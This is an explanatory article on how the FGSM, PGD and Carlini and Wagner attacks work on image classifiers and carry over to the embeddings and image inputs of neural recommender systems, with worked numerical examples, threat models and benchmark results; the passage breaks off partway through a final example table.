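# Fast gradient sign, projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner attacks on neural recommender systems

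## How an embedding-based recommender ranks items and what an attacker can change

A recommender system chooses a few items, such as films, songs, clothes or short videos, from a large catalogue to show each user. Many recommenders represent every user and every item by a vector of learned numbers, called an embedding, and rank items by comparing the user's vector with each item's. Adversarial attacks make small, calculated changes to the embeddings, or to the data behind them, that make the ranking go wrong. Three ways of calculating these changes come from research on image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that increases the model's error, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that causes a chosen error.

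*A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) credits the first formal study of such attacks on recommenders to *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018). He, He and colleagues attacked matrix factorization, the simplest embedding model, and most later work used it or a closely related model.

### From clicks to a ranked list

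Recommenders mostly learn from implicit feedback, which is the purchases, clicks and views that a system logs without asking users for their opinions. These logs contain only positive cases, so if a user has never bought a certain kettle, the log doesn't show whether they dislike it or might buy it next week. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) showed in *BPR* that a model cannot rank the items still open for recommendation if it is trained to output 1 for every recorded pair of user and item and 0 for every other pair, and fits the data perfectly. It gives all of those items a score of 0.

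Matrix factorization gives user u an embedding p_u and item i an embedding q_i, both with the same number of coordinates. The preference score is their inner product:

s_ui = p_u · q_i

If a user has the embedding (1, 2), a kettle has (2, 1) and a lamp has (1, 1), the kettle scores 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and the lamp scores 3, so the kettle ranks higher. Training finds coordinates that fit the log, and nobody decides what they mean. The system scores every item the user has not yet interacted with, sorts the items by score and shows the first K, called the top-K list. Large platforms often use one model to pick a set of candidates and another to put them in order, as Liu and Larson (2021) do in their experiments in *Adversarial Item Promotion*. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, still use the inner product to score short videos, with a network that computes the user's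 vector from the viewing history.

To train the embeddings, Rendle and colleagues compare items in pairs. Each training example is a triplet (u, i, j), in which user u chose item i and has no recorded interaction with item j, and the working assumption is that u prefers i. The model's probability for that preference is σ(s_ui − s_uj), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR) loss for one triplet:

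−ln σ(s_ui − s_uj)

A further term penalizes large parameters. The difference s_ui − s_uj is called the margin. If our user chose the kettle and not the lamp, the margin is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; a margin of 3 would reduce the loss to 0.05. Training samples triplets at random because there are too many to go through. For example, He and colleagues use Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins at cafés, shops and other places. It has about 1.25 million interactions and 52,400 places, which makes roughly 65 billion triplets. Matrix factorization with this loss is called BPR-MF.

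### Why a ranking model can be attacked like a classifier

An attack on an image classifier needs an input, a correct label and a loss that varies smoothly with the input, so that the attacker can change the input to increase the loss. He and colleagues point out that BPR, though a ranking method, is in effect a classifier of triplets. Given the input (u, i, j), the model must decide whether i should score above j, and it is correct when the margin is positive. The loss is also differentiable, so an attacker can use the gradient to increase the loss that training uses it to reduce.

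In the kettle and lamp example, a small change to one embedding is enough to reverse the ranking. Adding (0.3, 0.4) to the lamp's embedding makes it (1.3, 1.4) and raises the lamp's score from 3 to 4.1, which puts the lamp above the kettle. The margin falls to −0.1 and the loss more than doubles, to 0.74. Adding (0.4, −0.3), a change of the same length, would have lowered the lamp's score to 2.8 and widened the kettle's lead. Because the result depends on the direction of the change, the attacker uses the gradient to choose it.

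The analogy is looser for the damage an attack does. A classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a top-K list depends on how each item compares with the whole catalogue. Suppose a place in Gowalla is near the top of a user's list, and a perturbation makes the model rank it below an extra 1% of the other places. The model is barely worse at classifying triplets, but the place drops by more than 500 positions, which takes it off any list that a person would read.

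### Recommenders that look at pictures

A new item has no interactions, so matrix factorization has nothing from which to learn its embedding. This is the cold-start problem, and it is the main reason for adding images. He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, run each product photo through an image classifier that others have already trained and take 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers. These form the item's feature vector, f_i. A learned matrix E, shared by all items, reduces it to 20 or so visual dimensions, and the score becomes

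s_ui = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u · γ_i + θ_u · (E f_i) + β′ · f_i

Here γ_u · γ_i is the matrix factorization score in different notation. The vector θ_u holds the user's visual tastes, β′ holds the appeal of each visual feature across all users, and the remaining terms are offsets for the system, the user and the item. For cold items in Amazon's women's clothing data, VBPR ranked a held-out purchase above an unchosen item in 68% of comparisons. BPR-MF did so in 53%, close to the 50% expected from chance.

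An attacker can change the last two terms by altering the item's image. If f_i changes by δ, the score for user u changes by θ_u · (E δ) + β′ · δ. The first part varies by user, but the second is the same for everyone, so one altered photo can raise an item's score for all users. The fewer interactions an item has, the more its score depends on the image. Liu and Larson also expect attacks when an item is new because a platform can stop merchants from replacing images once the item has started to collect interactions, but it has to accept some image at the start.

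Other recommenders are not linear in this way. Neural collaborative filtering passes the user and item embeddings through a multi-layer network, either in place of the inner product or alongside it. Graph networks treat the log as a graph linking users to items, and compute each user's or item's embedding partly from its neighbours' embeddings.

### Why the pixel attacks do not transfer directly

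The raw input to BPR-MF is a triplet of one user ID and two item IDs, which cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel can. If a pixel's brightness changes from 120 to 122, the photo still shows the same shoe. IDs are whole numbers, and item 18 is no closer in meaning to item 17 than item 40,000 is. Deldjoo and colleagues note that adding δ to an ID can simply give another user's ID. He and colleagues make the same point about triplets. Replacing user u with another user may also change the right answer, so an "error" on the altered triplet proves nothing. Interaction records are also discrete, since a click either happened or did not.

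He and colleagues therefore attacked the embeddings instead of the IDs, because embeddings are continuous and gradients can be computed for them. The point of an image attack is that a person should not notice the change, but this requirement has no counterpart for embeddings, which nobody looks at. Deldjoo and colleagues leave open how to express "inconspicuous" for a recommender. In embedding space, the perturbation budget ε (the largest change the attack may make) is a chosen number unrelated to what anyone can see.

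### Four places where a change can enter

*A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) sorts these attacks into changes to model parameters, changes to content, and poisoned training data. Splitting the content changes into two groups is useful because altering a photo requires very different access from altering the features computed from it.

| Where the change enters | Access it requires | Who could have that access |
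|---|---|---|
| Learned embeddings | Writing to the trained model | Platform staff or an intruder; in a limited way, participants in federated training |
| Extracted features | Writing to the platform's stored feature vectors | Platform staff or an intruder |
| Raw images and text | Uploading or editing an item | Sellers, video creators |
| Interaction records | Accounts that can click, buy or rate | Almost anyone, within the number of fake accounts that goes unnoticed |

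**Learned embeddings.** An attacker who could overwrite the embeddings could produce any ranking and would not need a small perturbation, as the literature mostly accepts. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020) says it does not assume an adversary who gets into the system and changes its parameters. It studies whether training produces a model that small variations can severely degrade, and suggests that such variations could arise innocently from updates when new users or products arrive. The experiments therefore mainly test stability. They are harsher than ordinary drift, because nothing steers ordinary updates in the most damaging direction.

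Federated learning is the partial exception, because users' devices train the model jointly and send their updates to a server. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists malicious updates from these devices as a way to gain control over the model's parameters. But the server combines updates from many devices, so one device has far less control than an attacker who could shift every embedding by ε.

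**Extracted features** are vectors inside the platform, between the image model and the recommender. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2020), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, stress that an outsider cannot set them directly. Every pixel influences every feature, so finding a photo that changes only one feature is intractable. Perturbing the features is again mostly a test of stability.

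An outside attacker can realistically change an item's raw images and text. Catalogues can contain millions of items, and Cohen and colleagues note that shops and media sites rely on item providers for pictures. Amazon lets sellers upload product photos, and YouTube lets creators upload thumbnails. The image determines the features and the features enter the score, so by the chain rule the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is the product of two parts, one for the recommender and one for the image model. Anybody can often download the image model, which lets the attacker compute the second part.

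Papers differ widely in what else they assume the attacker knows. Liu and Larson define three levels. The strongest attacker is an insider who has the user embeddings. They call this scenario not particularly realistic and keep it as an upper bound. The middle attacker knows the image model and can name one item that sells well, and the weakest has only that kind of market knowledge. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows neither the recommender nor the image model but can see some users' interactions and replace the images of the items to promote.

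Platforms also process what people upload. Wang and colleagues ran a pixel attack on a video recommender with full knowledge of its model, then passed the attacked videos through a simulated platform channel with video compression, rescaling, cropping and JPEG. Processing cut the share of targeted users who had the attacked videos in their top 500 from 91.5% to 0.6%. Visible edits to covers, titles and hashtags survived much better, raising the same measure from 1.5% to 15.2%. This was one experiment on video, and a shop may process still photos less heavily, but the result is relevant to the older image studies. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, saved their attacked images in a lossless format because compression might weaken the attack.

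An attacker can alter the interaction records by adding fake accounts with invented clicks or ratings. This is the oldest attack on recommenders and is known as shilling. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) assumes a typical attacker, who can access part of the training data, has no knowledge of the model, and can add a limited number of fake profiles with only a few items in each. *Spattack* (2025), which deals with federated recommenders, criticizes several earlier attacks for needing the complete interaction history, which outsiders seldom have.

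### When the attack happens and what the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes evasion attacks from poisoning attacks. Evasion alters the inputs to a trained model, for example by retouching a sandal photo so that a classifier labels it a running shoe. Poisoning interferes with training, for example by registering fifty accounts that all "buy" the sandal before the next training run.

Recommender experiments do not always fit a single attack category. In their image study, Anelli and colleagues alter photos to fool a fixed image classifier, which is evasion, but then train a new recommender on the altered photos, so the change reaches the recommender during training. Perturbing trained embeddings is also hard to classify, because NIST would count control of the parameters as model poisoning, yet nothing is retrained after the perturbation.

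A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In the earlier example, the attacker can see that the user's embedding is (1, 2), so raising the lamp's second coordinate increases its score twice as much as raising its first by the same amount. A black-box attacker would have to try changes and watch the ranking. NIST's definition of white-box also includes knowledge of the training data. According to NIST, the main reason to study such strong attackers is to test a system against the worst case.

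### Measuring the change and the damage

Two norms measure the size of a perturbation. The L2 norm is its length, and the L∞ norm is its largest coordinate in absolute value. The change (0.3, 0.4) that moved the lamp past the kettle has an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.4. L∞ limits are common for images. A limit of ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than 8.

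The L2 and L∞ norms nearly agree in two dimensions but differ more as the number of coordinates grows, which matters when comparing papers. He and colleagues limit the L2 length of the change to each embedding (they call this a max-norm constraint, which can mislead). Anelli and colleagues, in the multi-step attacks of their embedding study, clip every coordinate of the change to the range from −ε to ε. Their embeddings have 64 coordinates, so the change can have an L2 length of up to 8ε. An ε of 0.5 therefore allows a length of up to 0.5 under the first rule and up to 4 under the second. The scale of the embeddings also matters. Doubling every number in a matrix factorization model leaves its rankings unchanged but halves the size of a fixed ε relative to the embeddings.

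To measure an attack's damage, researchers usually hide one known interaction per user, train on the rest, and check where the hidden item ranks. The hit ratio at K is 1 if the item is in the top K and 0 if not, averaged over users. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, nDCG@K, also depends on the item's position in the list, and equals 1/log₂(r + 1) for a single hidden item at rank r within the top K. If an attack pushes the hidden item from first place to third in a top-10 list, the hit ratio stays at 1 while nDCG falls from 1 to 0.5. If the item drops to eleventh, both are 0. He and colleagues use a K of 100 by default, while the embedding study by Anelli and colleagues uses 10.

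Both measures record how badly the list serves the user, but they don't show who gained. For attacks that promote a type of product, Anelli and colleagues' image study uses the category hit ratio, CHR@K, which is the share of the top K places that go to items of the attacked category. Three sandals in a list of twenty give a CHR@20 of 0.15. The figures printed in the paper do not fit this definition, because running shoes average 4.7852 at K = 50 and a share cannot exceed 1. The values also grow almost in proportion to K, whereas a share would stay about level. For one recommender on the men's clothing data, sandals have 0.4857 at K = 20 and 1.1959 at K = 50. The figures look like counts of items per list, in which case 4.7852 would mean nearly five running shoes among fifty recommendations, or a CHR@50 of a little under 0.1.

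## The three attacks as designed for image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture as a long vector of pixel values, x, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. It computes a number called a logit for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, this loss equals −ln σ(m), where m is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. This is the BPR loss with logits in place of preference scores, so m corresponds to the margin between two items.

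FGSM, PGD and C&W are all white-box evasion attacks that use gradients with respect to the pixels.

### FGSM: one step that treats the loss as linear

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM and argued that linear behaviour is enough for tiny changes to fool a neural network, provided the input has many coordinates. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. If a model's score is w · x, a change δ alters the score by w · δ. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.1 and every input value changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score. The score of a 784-pixel digit image then rises by 0.78. With the same 0.01 change per value, the score of a 299 by 299 colour photo, which has 268,203 values, rises by 268.

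A network's loss is not linear in the pixels, but close to x a linear function approximates it:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ, where g is the gradient of L at x

FGSM maximizes the right-hand side exactly, under the rule that no coordinate of δ may exceed ε in size. The product g · δ is a sum of terms g_i δ_i, and the rule restricts each δ_i separately, so the attacker can maximize the terms one by one. Each is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i:

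δ = ε · sign(g)

The approximate loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g.

An L2 limit gives a different answer, because the coordinates have to share the budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points along g. The best step is therefore the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Recommender papers use this L2-scaled step on embeddings and still call it FGSM. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists both formulas and a third, which limits the sum of all absolute changes (the L1 norm). Under that limit, the best step puts the entire allowed change on the coordinate with the largest gradient. The same linear approximation can therefore change every pixel or just one, depending on the norm.

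For logistic regression, FGSM is exact. The loss depends only on the margin, which is linear in x, so the sign step increases the loss as much as the L∞ limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM also worked on deep networks. At the same ε, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Another misclassified 87.15% of altered images at ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes.

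### A linear example

Suppose a linear model has two inputs, weights (3, 4) and a margin of 1 at the point under attack. Changing the inputs by (a, b) makes the margin 1 + 3a + 4b, and the answer flips when the margin falls below 0. In BPR-MF, the margin has the same form if only one item's embedding changes, and the weights come from the user's embedding.

The sign step lowers both inputs by ε, so the margin becomes 1 − 7ε and reaches 0 at ε = 1/7, or about 0.143. The L2 norm of this change is √2/7, or about 0.202. The L2 step moves along (−0.6, −0.8), so the margin becomes 1 − 5ε and reaches 0 at ε = 0.2. That change is (−0.12, −0.16), which has an L∞ norm of 0.16. The sign step therefore crosses the boundary with a smaller change in L∞ norm (0.143 against 0.16), while the L2 step does so with a smaller change in L2 norm (0.2 against 0.202).

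In this example the lengths differ by only 1%. If one of the 64 weights is far larger than the others, the sign step still moves all 64 coordinates by the same amount, so the change is nearly eight times as long as necessary.

The gradient of the loss is −σ(−m) · (3, 4). Its length depends on the margin m, but its direction is the same everywhere, so ten steps of a tenth of the size end at the same point as one full step.

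### BIM and PGD: many steps inside the same budget

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, turned FGSM into what they called the basic iterative method, or BIM. It starts at the original image, takes a small sign step, clips the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range, and computes a new gradient there:

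x_0 = x,  x_(t+1) = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

With pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255, they set the step size α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8.

They compared BIM with FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but accuracy then barely changed until ε = 32. BIM caused more errors than FGSM for ε below 48. It stopped improving at larger budgets, whereas FGSM reduced accuracy almost to 0 at ε = 128, where its noise also made the pictures unrecognizable to people.

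PGD is the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. One run goes as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and take a step of size α (along its sign, for an L∞ limit).
3. If the new point lies outside the allowed region, move it to the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
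4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

Projection takes little computation for both common norms. With an L∞ limit it is the same clipping as in BIM, and with an L2 limit it shrinks the change to length ε if it is longer. The random start lets the attacker run PGD several times from different points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier. The widely used attack library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD with an L∞ limit and no random start.

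Iterating helps when the gradient changes direction inside the allowed region. Suppose the margin is 1 + a − 4b − 20ab, where a and b are changes to two inputs and neither may exceed 0.2 in size. At the start, lowering a and raising b both reduce the margin, so the sign step goes to (−0.2, 0.2). The margin there is still 0.8, because the last term adds 0.8. An iterated attack with steps of 0.04 starts in the same direction. After two steps b is 0.08, and raising a now reduces the margin, so the attack begins to raise a. The projection keeps b at 0.2 once it gets there. After nine steps the attack reaches (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is −0.4 and the classifier's answer has changed.

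PGD can do better than FGSM only where the loss is nonlinear. Under an L∞ limit, the loss must also curve enough to change the sign of at least one coordinate of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues observe that at small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. On a linear model, a random start can even make PGD do worse than FGSM. A coordinate that starts at the wrong end of its range has to move 2ε, and with too few steps PGD stops before the point that FGSM reaches in one step.

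PGD's measured advantage over FGSM depends on the network. On an ordinary MNIST network, FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so PGD could reduce it little further. The gap was wider on networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, one such network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD misses inputs with much higher loss. For individual images, they started it from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence covers one loss function on the networks they tried, and later work found cases where PGD with standard settings fails badly.

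### C&W: the smallest change that causes a chosen error

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a better test for defences, because an attack may fail either because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. They tested defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

They begin with the problem itself: find the smallest δ for which the classifier assigns x + δ to a chosen class t, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. An optimizer cannot work on this directly, because the condition "the answer is t" jumps from false to true and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function f that is zero or negative only when the classifier answers t. They then add f to the size of the change, with a weight c:

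minimize ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

After trying seven candidates, they settled on a function of the logits Z:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t, −κ )

The inner difference is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. While it is positive, reducing f narrows that lead. The function f stops falling once the target leads by the confidence κ. With κ = 0, this happens as soon as the target ties with the strongest other class, and the optimizer then only shrinks δ. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 for their main comparisons. They use high-confidence examples to fool a second model whose gradients the attacker has not used.

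The choice of f affected the size of the change to the image. In tests on MNIST with random target classes, the average change had an L2 length of 4.35 when f was based on cross-entropy and 3.47 when it used the logits. Carlini and Wagner explain that the gradient of cross-entropy is tiny near the original image and grows roughly exponentially on the way to the target. A weight c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later. The logits change almost linearly along the same path, so a single c works for the whole search.

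To keep pixels in range, C&W does not clip them. It replaces each pixel by a function of a new variable v_i:

x_i + δ_i = ½ (tanh(v_i) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1 for any v_i, so the optimizer can change v freely. A v_i of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, 1 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. Clipping can interfere with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner use. But in their tests, the choice between clipping and tanh made little difference once f was good. Clipping after every step gave an average length of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 with tanh.

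The remaining setting is c. If c is too small, the optimizer barely changes the image and the attack fails. If c is too large, the optimizer prioritizes misclassification and does little to keep the change small. C&W uses binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

In the linear example, the best direction is again (−0.6, −0.8), so C&W only has to choose the length r. With κ = 0, the objective is r² + c · max(1 − 5r, 0). For c below 0.08, the minimum is at r = 2.5c, which is too short. For instance, c = 0.05 gives r = 0.125 and leaves a margin of 0.375. At c = 0.08, the length reaches 0.2 and the margin reaches 0. After a long search, C&W finds the same change that the L2 step finds with one gradient. Setting κ to 1 would double the length to 0.4.

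On real networks C&W clearly beat FGSM, but its lead over the iterated attack was small. Carlini and Wagner compared an L∞ version of C&W with both sign attacks, searching for the smallest ε at which each sign attack worked. With random targets on CIFAR-10, C&W needed an average L∞ change of 0.013 and the iterated sign attack 0.014, and both always succeeded. FGSM succeeded on only 51% of images and needed 0.029 on those. When the attacker could pick the easiest target class, the iterated attack did better than C&W, needing 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. This result contradicts Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks find closer examples on every dataset.

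Against defensive distillation, C&W succeeded on every image, while the earlier attacks all failed. Distillation had made the logits about 100 times larger. Softmax then gave the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to 0 in floating-point arithmetic, which left attacks that followed this gradient with no direction to go in. C&W's objective uses the logits, which do not saturate in this way. Carlini and Wagner also found that an older attack, based on the L-BFGS optimizer, no longer failed once they gave it their logit-based objective. This suggests that the objective mattered more here than the search method.

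With two classes, cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows, so their gradients point in opposite directions. A sign step or an L2-scaled step is therefore the same whether the attack raises cross-entropy or lowers the margin, except when the cross-entropy gradient rounds to 0. At a margin of 20, the probability of the correct class is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as 1. With more than two classes, the steps can also differ in direction, because cross-entropy mixes the gradients of all the classes.

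### Most damage within a budget, or least change for an error

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM, BIM and PGD, which search for the largest error within a given ε, and minimum-norm attacks, such as C&W, which search for the smallest change that causes an error.

This difference can make either kind of attack look weak. In the linear example with an L2 budget of 0.5, PGD uses the whole budget, pushing the margin to −1.5 and raising the loss to 1.70. C&W with κ = 0 stops at a length of 0.2, where the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. PGD looks better when we compare losses and C&W when we compare perturbation sizes, even though each attack has solved its own problem perfectly.

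A fair comparison has to measure both kinds of attack in the same way. Cinà and colleagues therefore run each fixed-budget attack up to ten times per image. They double ε after a failure or halve it after a success until they bracket the smallest budget that works, then narrow the range by binary search. Every attack then yields one smallest change per image. They use these to plot the model's accuracy against ε, which gives both usual measures. The success rate at a budget of 8/255 is the share of images with a smallest change of 8/255 or less, and the median smallest change is the budget at which half the attacks succeed.

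The norm has to match as well. In their image study of recommenders, Anelli and colleagues use FGSM and PGD with L∞ limits and C&W in L2, so C&W differs from the other two in norm as well as in the question it is used to answer. An experiment by Korotkova and Katrutsa shows how misleading mismatched norms can be. They attacked a logistic regression model that classified 92.68% of clean MNIST images correctly, using ε = 0.1 for both FGSM and PGD. FGSM had an L∞ limit, so it could change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.1. PGD had an L1 limit, so its changes to all the pixels together could add up to at most 0.1, which is 1/784 of the total FGSM was allowed. FGSM cut accuracy to 0.44%, while three steps of PGD left it at 92.66%. The table would make PGD look useless to someone who hadn't read the caption, though Korotkova and Katrutsa include FGSM only as a reference and state its norm.

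### What the attacks cost

The main cost of all these attacks is computing gradients, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The original settings differ enormously:

| Attack and setting | Gradients per image |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| BIM at ε = 8, by Kurakin and colleagues | 10 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, by Mądry and colleagues | 7 or 20 |
| PGD on MNIST, 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, by Mądry and colleagues | 2,000 |
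| C&W, 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, by Carlini and Wagner | 200,000 |

The last figure is more than most cases need, since Carlini and Wagner report that Adam came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. They also report that their attacks were about 10 times slower than the iterated sign attack and 10 to 100 times slower than other earlier attacks for these norms. No image took more than a few minutes, which is fast enough for an attacker altering one photo. The slow speed is a much bigger problem for adversarial training, which has to compute new perturbations throughout training.

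Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor indicator of how strong a test is.

### How researchers test image models now

The standard test in 2025 and 2026 is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed after many published defences had turned out to be weak. They identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes of failure in PGD. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε. If progress has been poor at a set checkpoint, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a new loss, which divides the difference between two logits by another such difference so that rescaling the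 logits has no effect. It also includes FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs only the model's outputs. An image that resists every attack goes through 1,900 iterations of the white-box attacks and 5,000 Square Attack queries.

Croce and Hein also measured how much each change to PGD contributes by attacking 43 models trained to withstand L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Replacing the loss with Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits lowered this to 50.42%. Keeping cross-entropy and switching to Auto-PGD lowered it only to 54.00%, so the change of loss helped more than the better step-size rule. The logit difference is not stronger on every model, however. When Mądry and colleagues used it inside PGD on their CIFAR-10 network, it was slightly weaker than cross-entropy, leaving 46.8%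 accuracy against 45.8%. They labelled those rows "CW", but the rows report PGD with a borrowed loss and a fixed budget, so they don't measure the performance of the C&W search for the smallest change.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that scores defended models with AutoAttack under stated norms and budgets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses it as the reference and analyses its 186 models. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, the most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images. The average robust accuracy under that limit is 53.44%, compared with 76.36% for the models tested with an L2 limit of 0.5. The L2 budget is smaller, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74.

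AttackBench ranks attacks, while RobustBench ranks models. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations with a cap of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 gradient steps. An attack scores 100 if it always finds the smallest change found by any tested attack. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, the best version of Auto-PGD scored 97.6, BIM 94.6 and FGSM 62.9. The L∞ version of C&W scored 62.5, slightly below FGSM. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its search because the usual 10,000 steps for each c exceed the cap, so the version they tested differs slightly from the 2016 attack. The more common L2 version was in neither the top five nor the bottom five attacks for its norm.

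An attack's score can also vary widely between implementations. On ImageNet with an L2 limit, Auto-PGD scored 95.9 in one library and 36.2 in its original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different default loss functions. *AttackBench* (2025), the published version, advises testing new defences against attacks other than the usual ones and has a leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating.

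FGSM, PGD and C&W remain in use as baselines. *VoteAlign* (November 2026), a paper on detecting attacked images, lists all three among the standard white-box attacks and names AutoAttack as the tool for evaluating robustness. It separates attacks that target only the classifier from adaptive attacks, which also take the detector into account.

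## One gradient step on user and item embeddings

He and colleagues carried the one-step attack over from pixels to the embeddings of a trained BPR-MF model. They look for the change that raises the BPR loss most while its L2 norm stays within ε. An exact solution is intractable, because the loss contains products of user and item embeddings and then passes them through the nonlinear function σ. They therefore replace the loss with a linear approximation, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for images, and move each embedding along its gradient:

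Δ = ε · Γ / ‖Γ‖

Here Γ is the gradient of the BPR loss with respect to the embedding.

The formula is the L2-scaled step, which doesn't take the gradient's sign, so He and colleagues correctly call it the fast gradient method. The word "sign" reappears in later sources. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) describes the method as inspired by the fast gradient sign method, and the documentation of Elliot, a software library for recommender experiments, lists the attack as "FGSM-based".

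### A separate budget for every embedding

ε limits each embedding separately, so the attack on Gowalla moves 106,556 vectors (54,156 users and 52,400 places) by the full ε each. Joined into one vector, these changes have a length of about 326ε.

A limit on the whole embedding matrix would be far stricter than a limit on each embedding. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) adapts the attack to UltraGCN, a graph-based recommender that also ranks by inner products, and sets one budget for the whole user matrix and another for the whole item matrix. If the norm is the L2 length of all the entries together, an ε of 1 on a user matrix as large as Gowalla's would let a typical user embedding move by only 0.004, while the same ε under He and colleagues' rule would let every user embedding move by 1.

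The two rules also distribute the change differently. A shared budget moves the embeddings with the largest gradients most, while separate budgets move an embedding that hardly affects the loss as far as one that affects it strongly.

### The gradients for one triplet

For a triplet (u, i, j), the margin is

m = p_u · (q_i − q_j)

and the loss is −ln σ(m). The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). Multiplying it by the derivative of m with respect to each embedding gives the three gradients:

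- user: Γ_u = −(1 − σ(m)) (q_i − q_j)
- chosen item: Γ_i = −(1 − σ(m)) p_u
- unchosen item: Γ_j = (1 − σ(m)) p_u

The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong order. For a single triplet, it cancels when the attacker divides by the length of the gradient, so the step doesn't depend on that probability. The step moves the chosen item's embedding in the direction opposite to the user's embedding and the unchosen item's embedding in the same direction as the user's. It moves the user's embedding in the direction from the chosen item to the unchosen one.

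### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the user's embedding is (2, 1), the chosen item's is (1, 0.5) and the unchosen item's is (0.5, 0.5). The scores are 2.5 and 1.5, so the margin is 1.0. With ε = 0.5 on each vector, the attack makes these changes:

| Embedding | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | (2, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1) |
| Chosen item | (1, 0.5) | (−0.447, −0.224) | (0.553, 0.276) |
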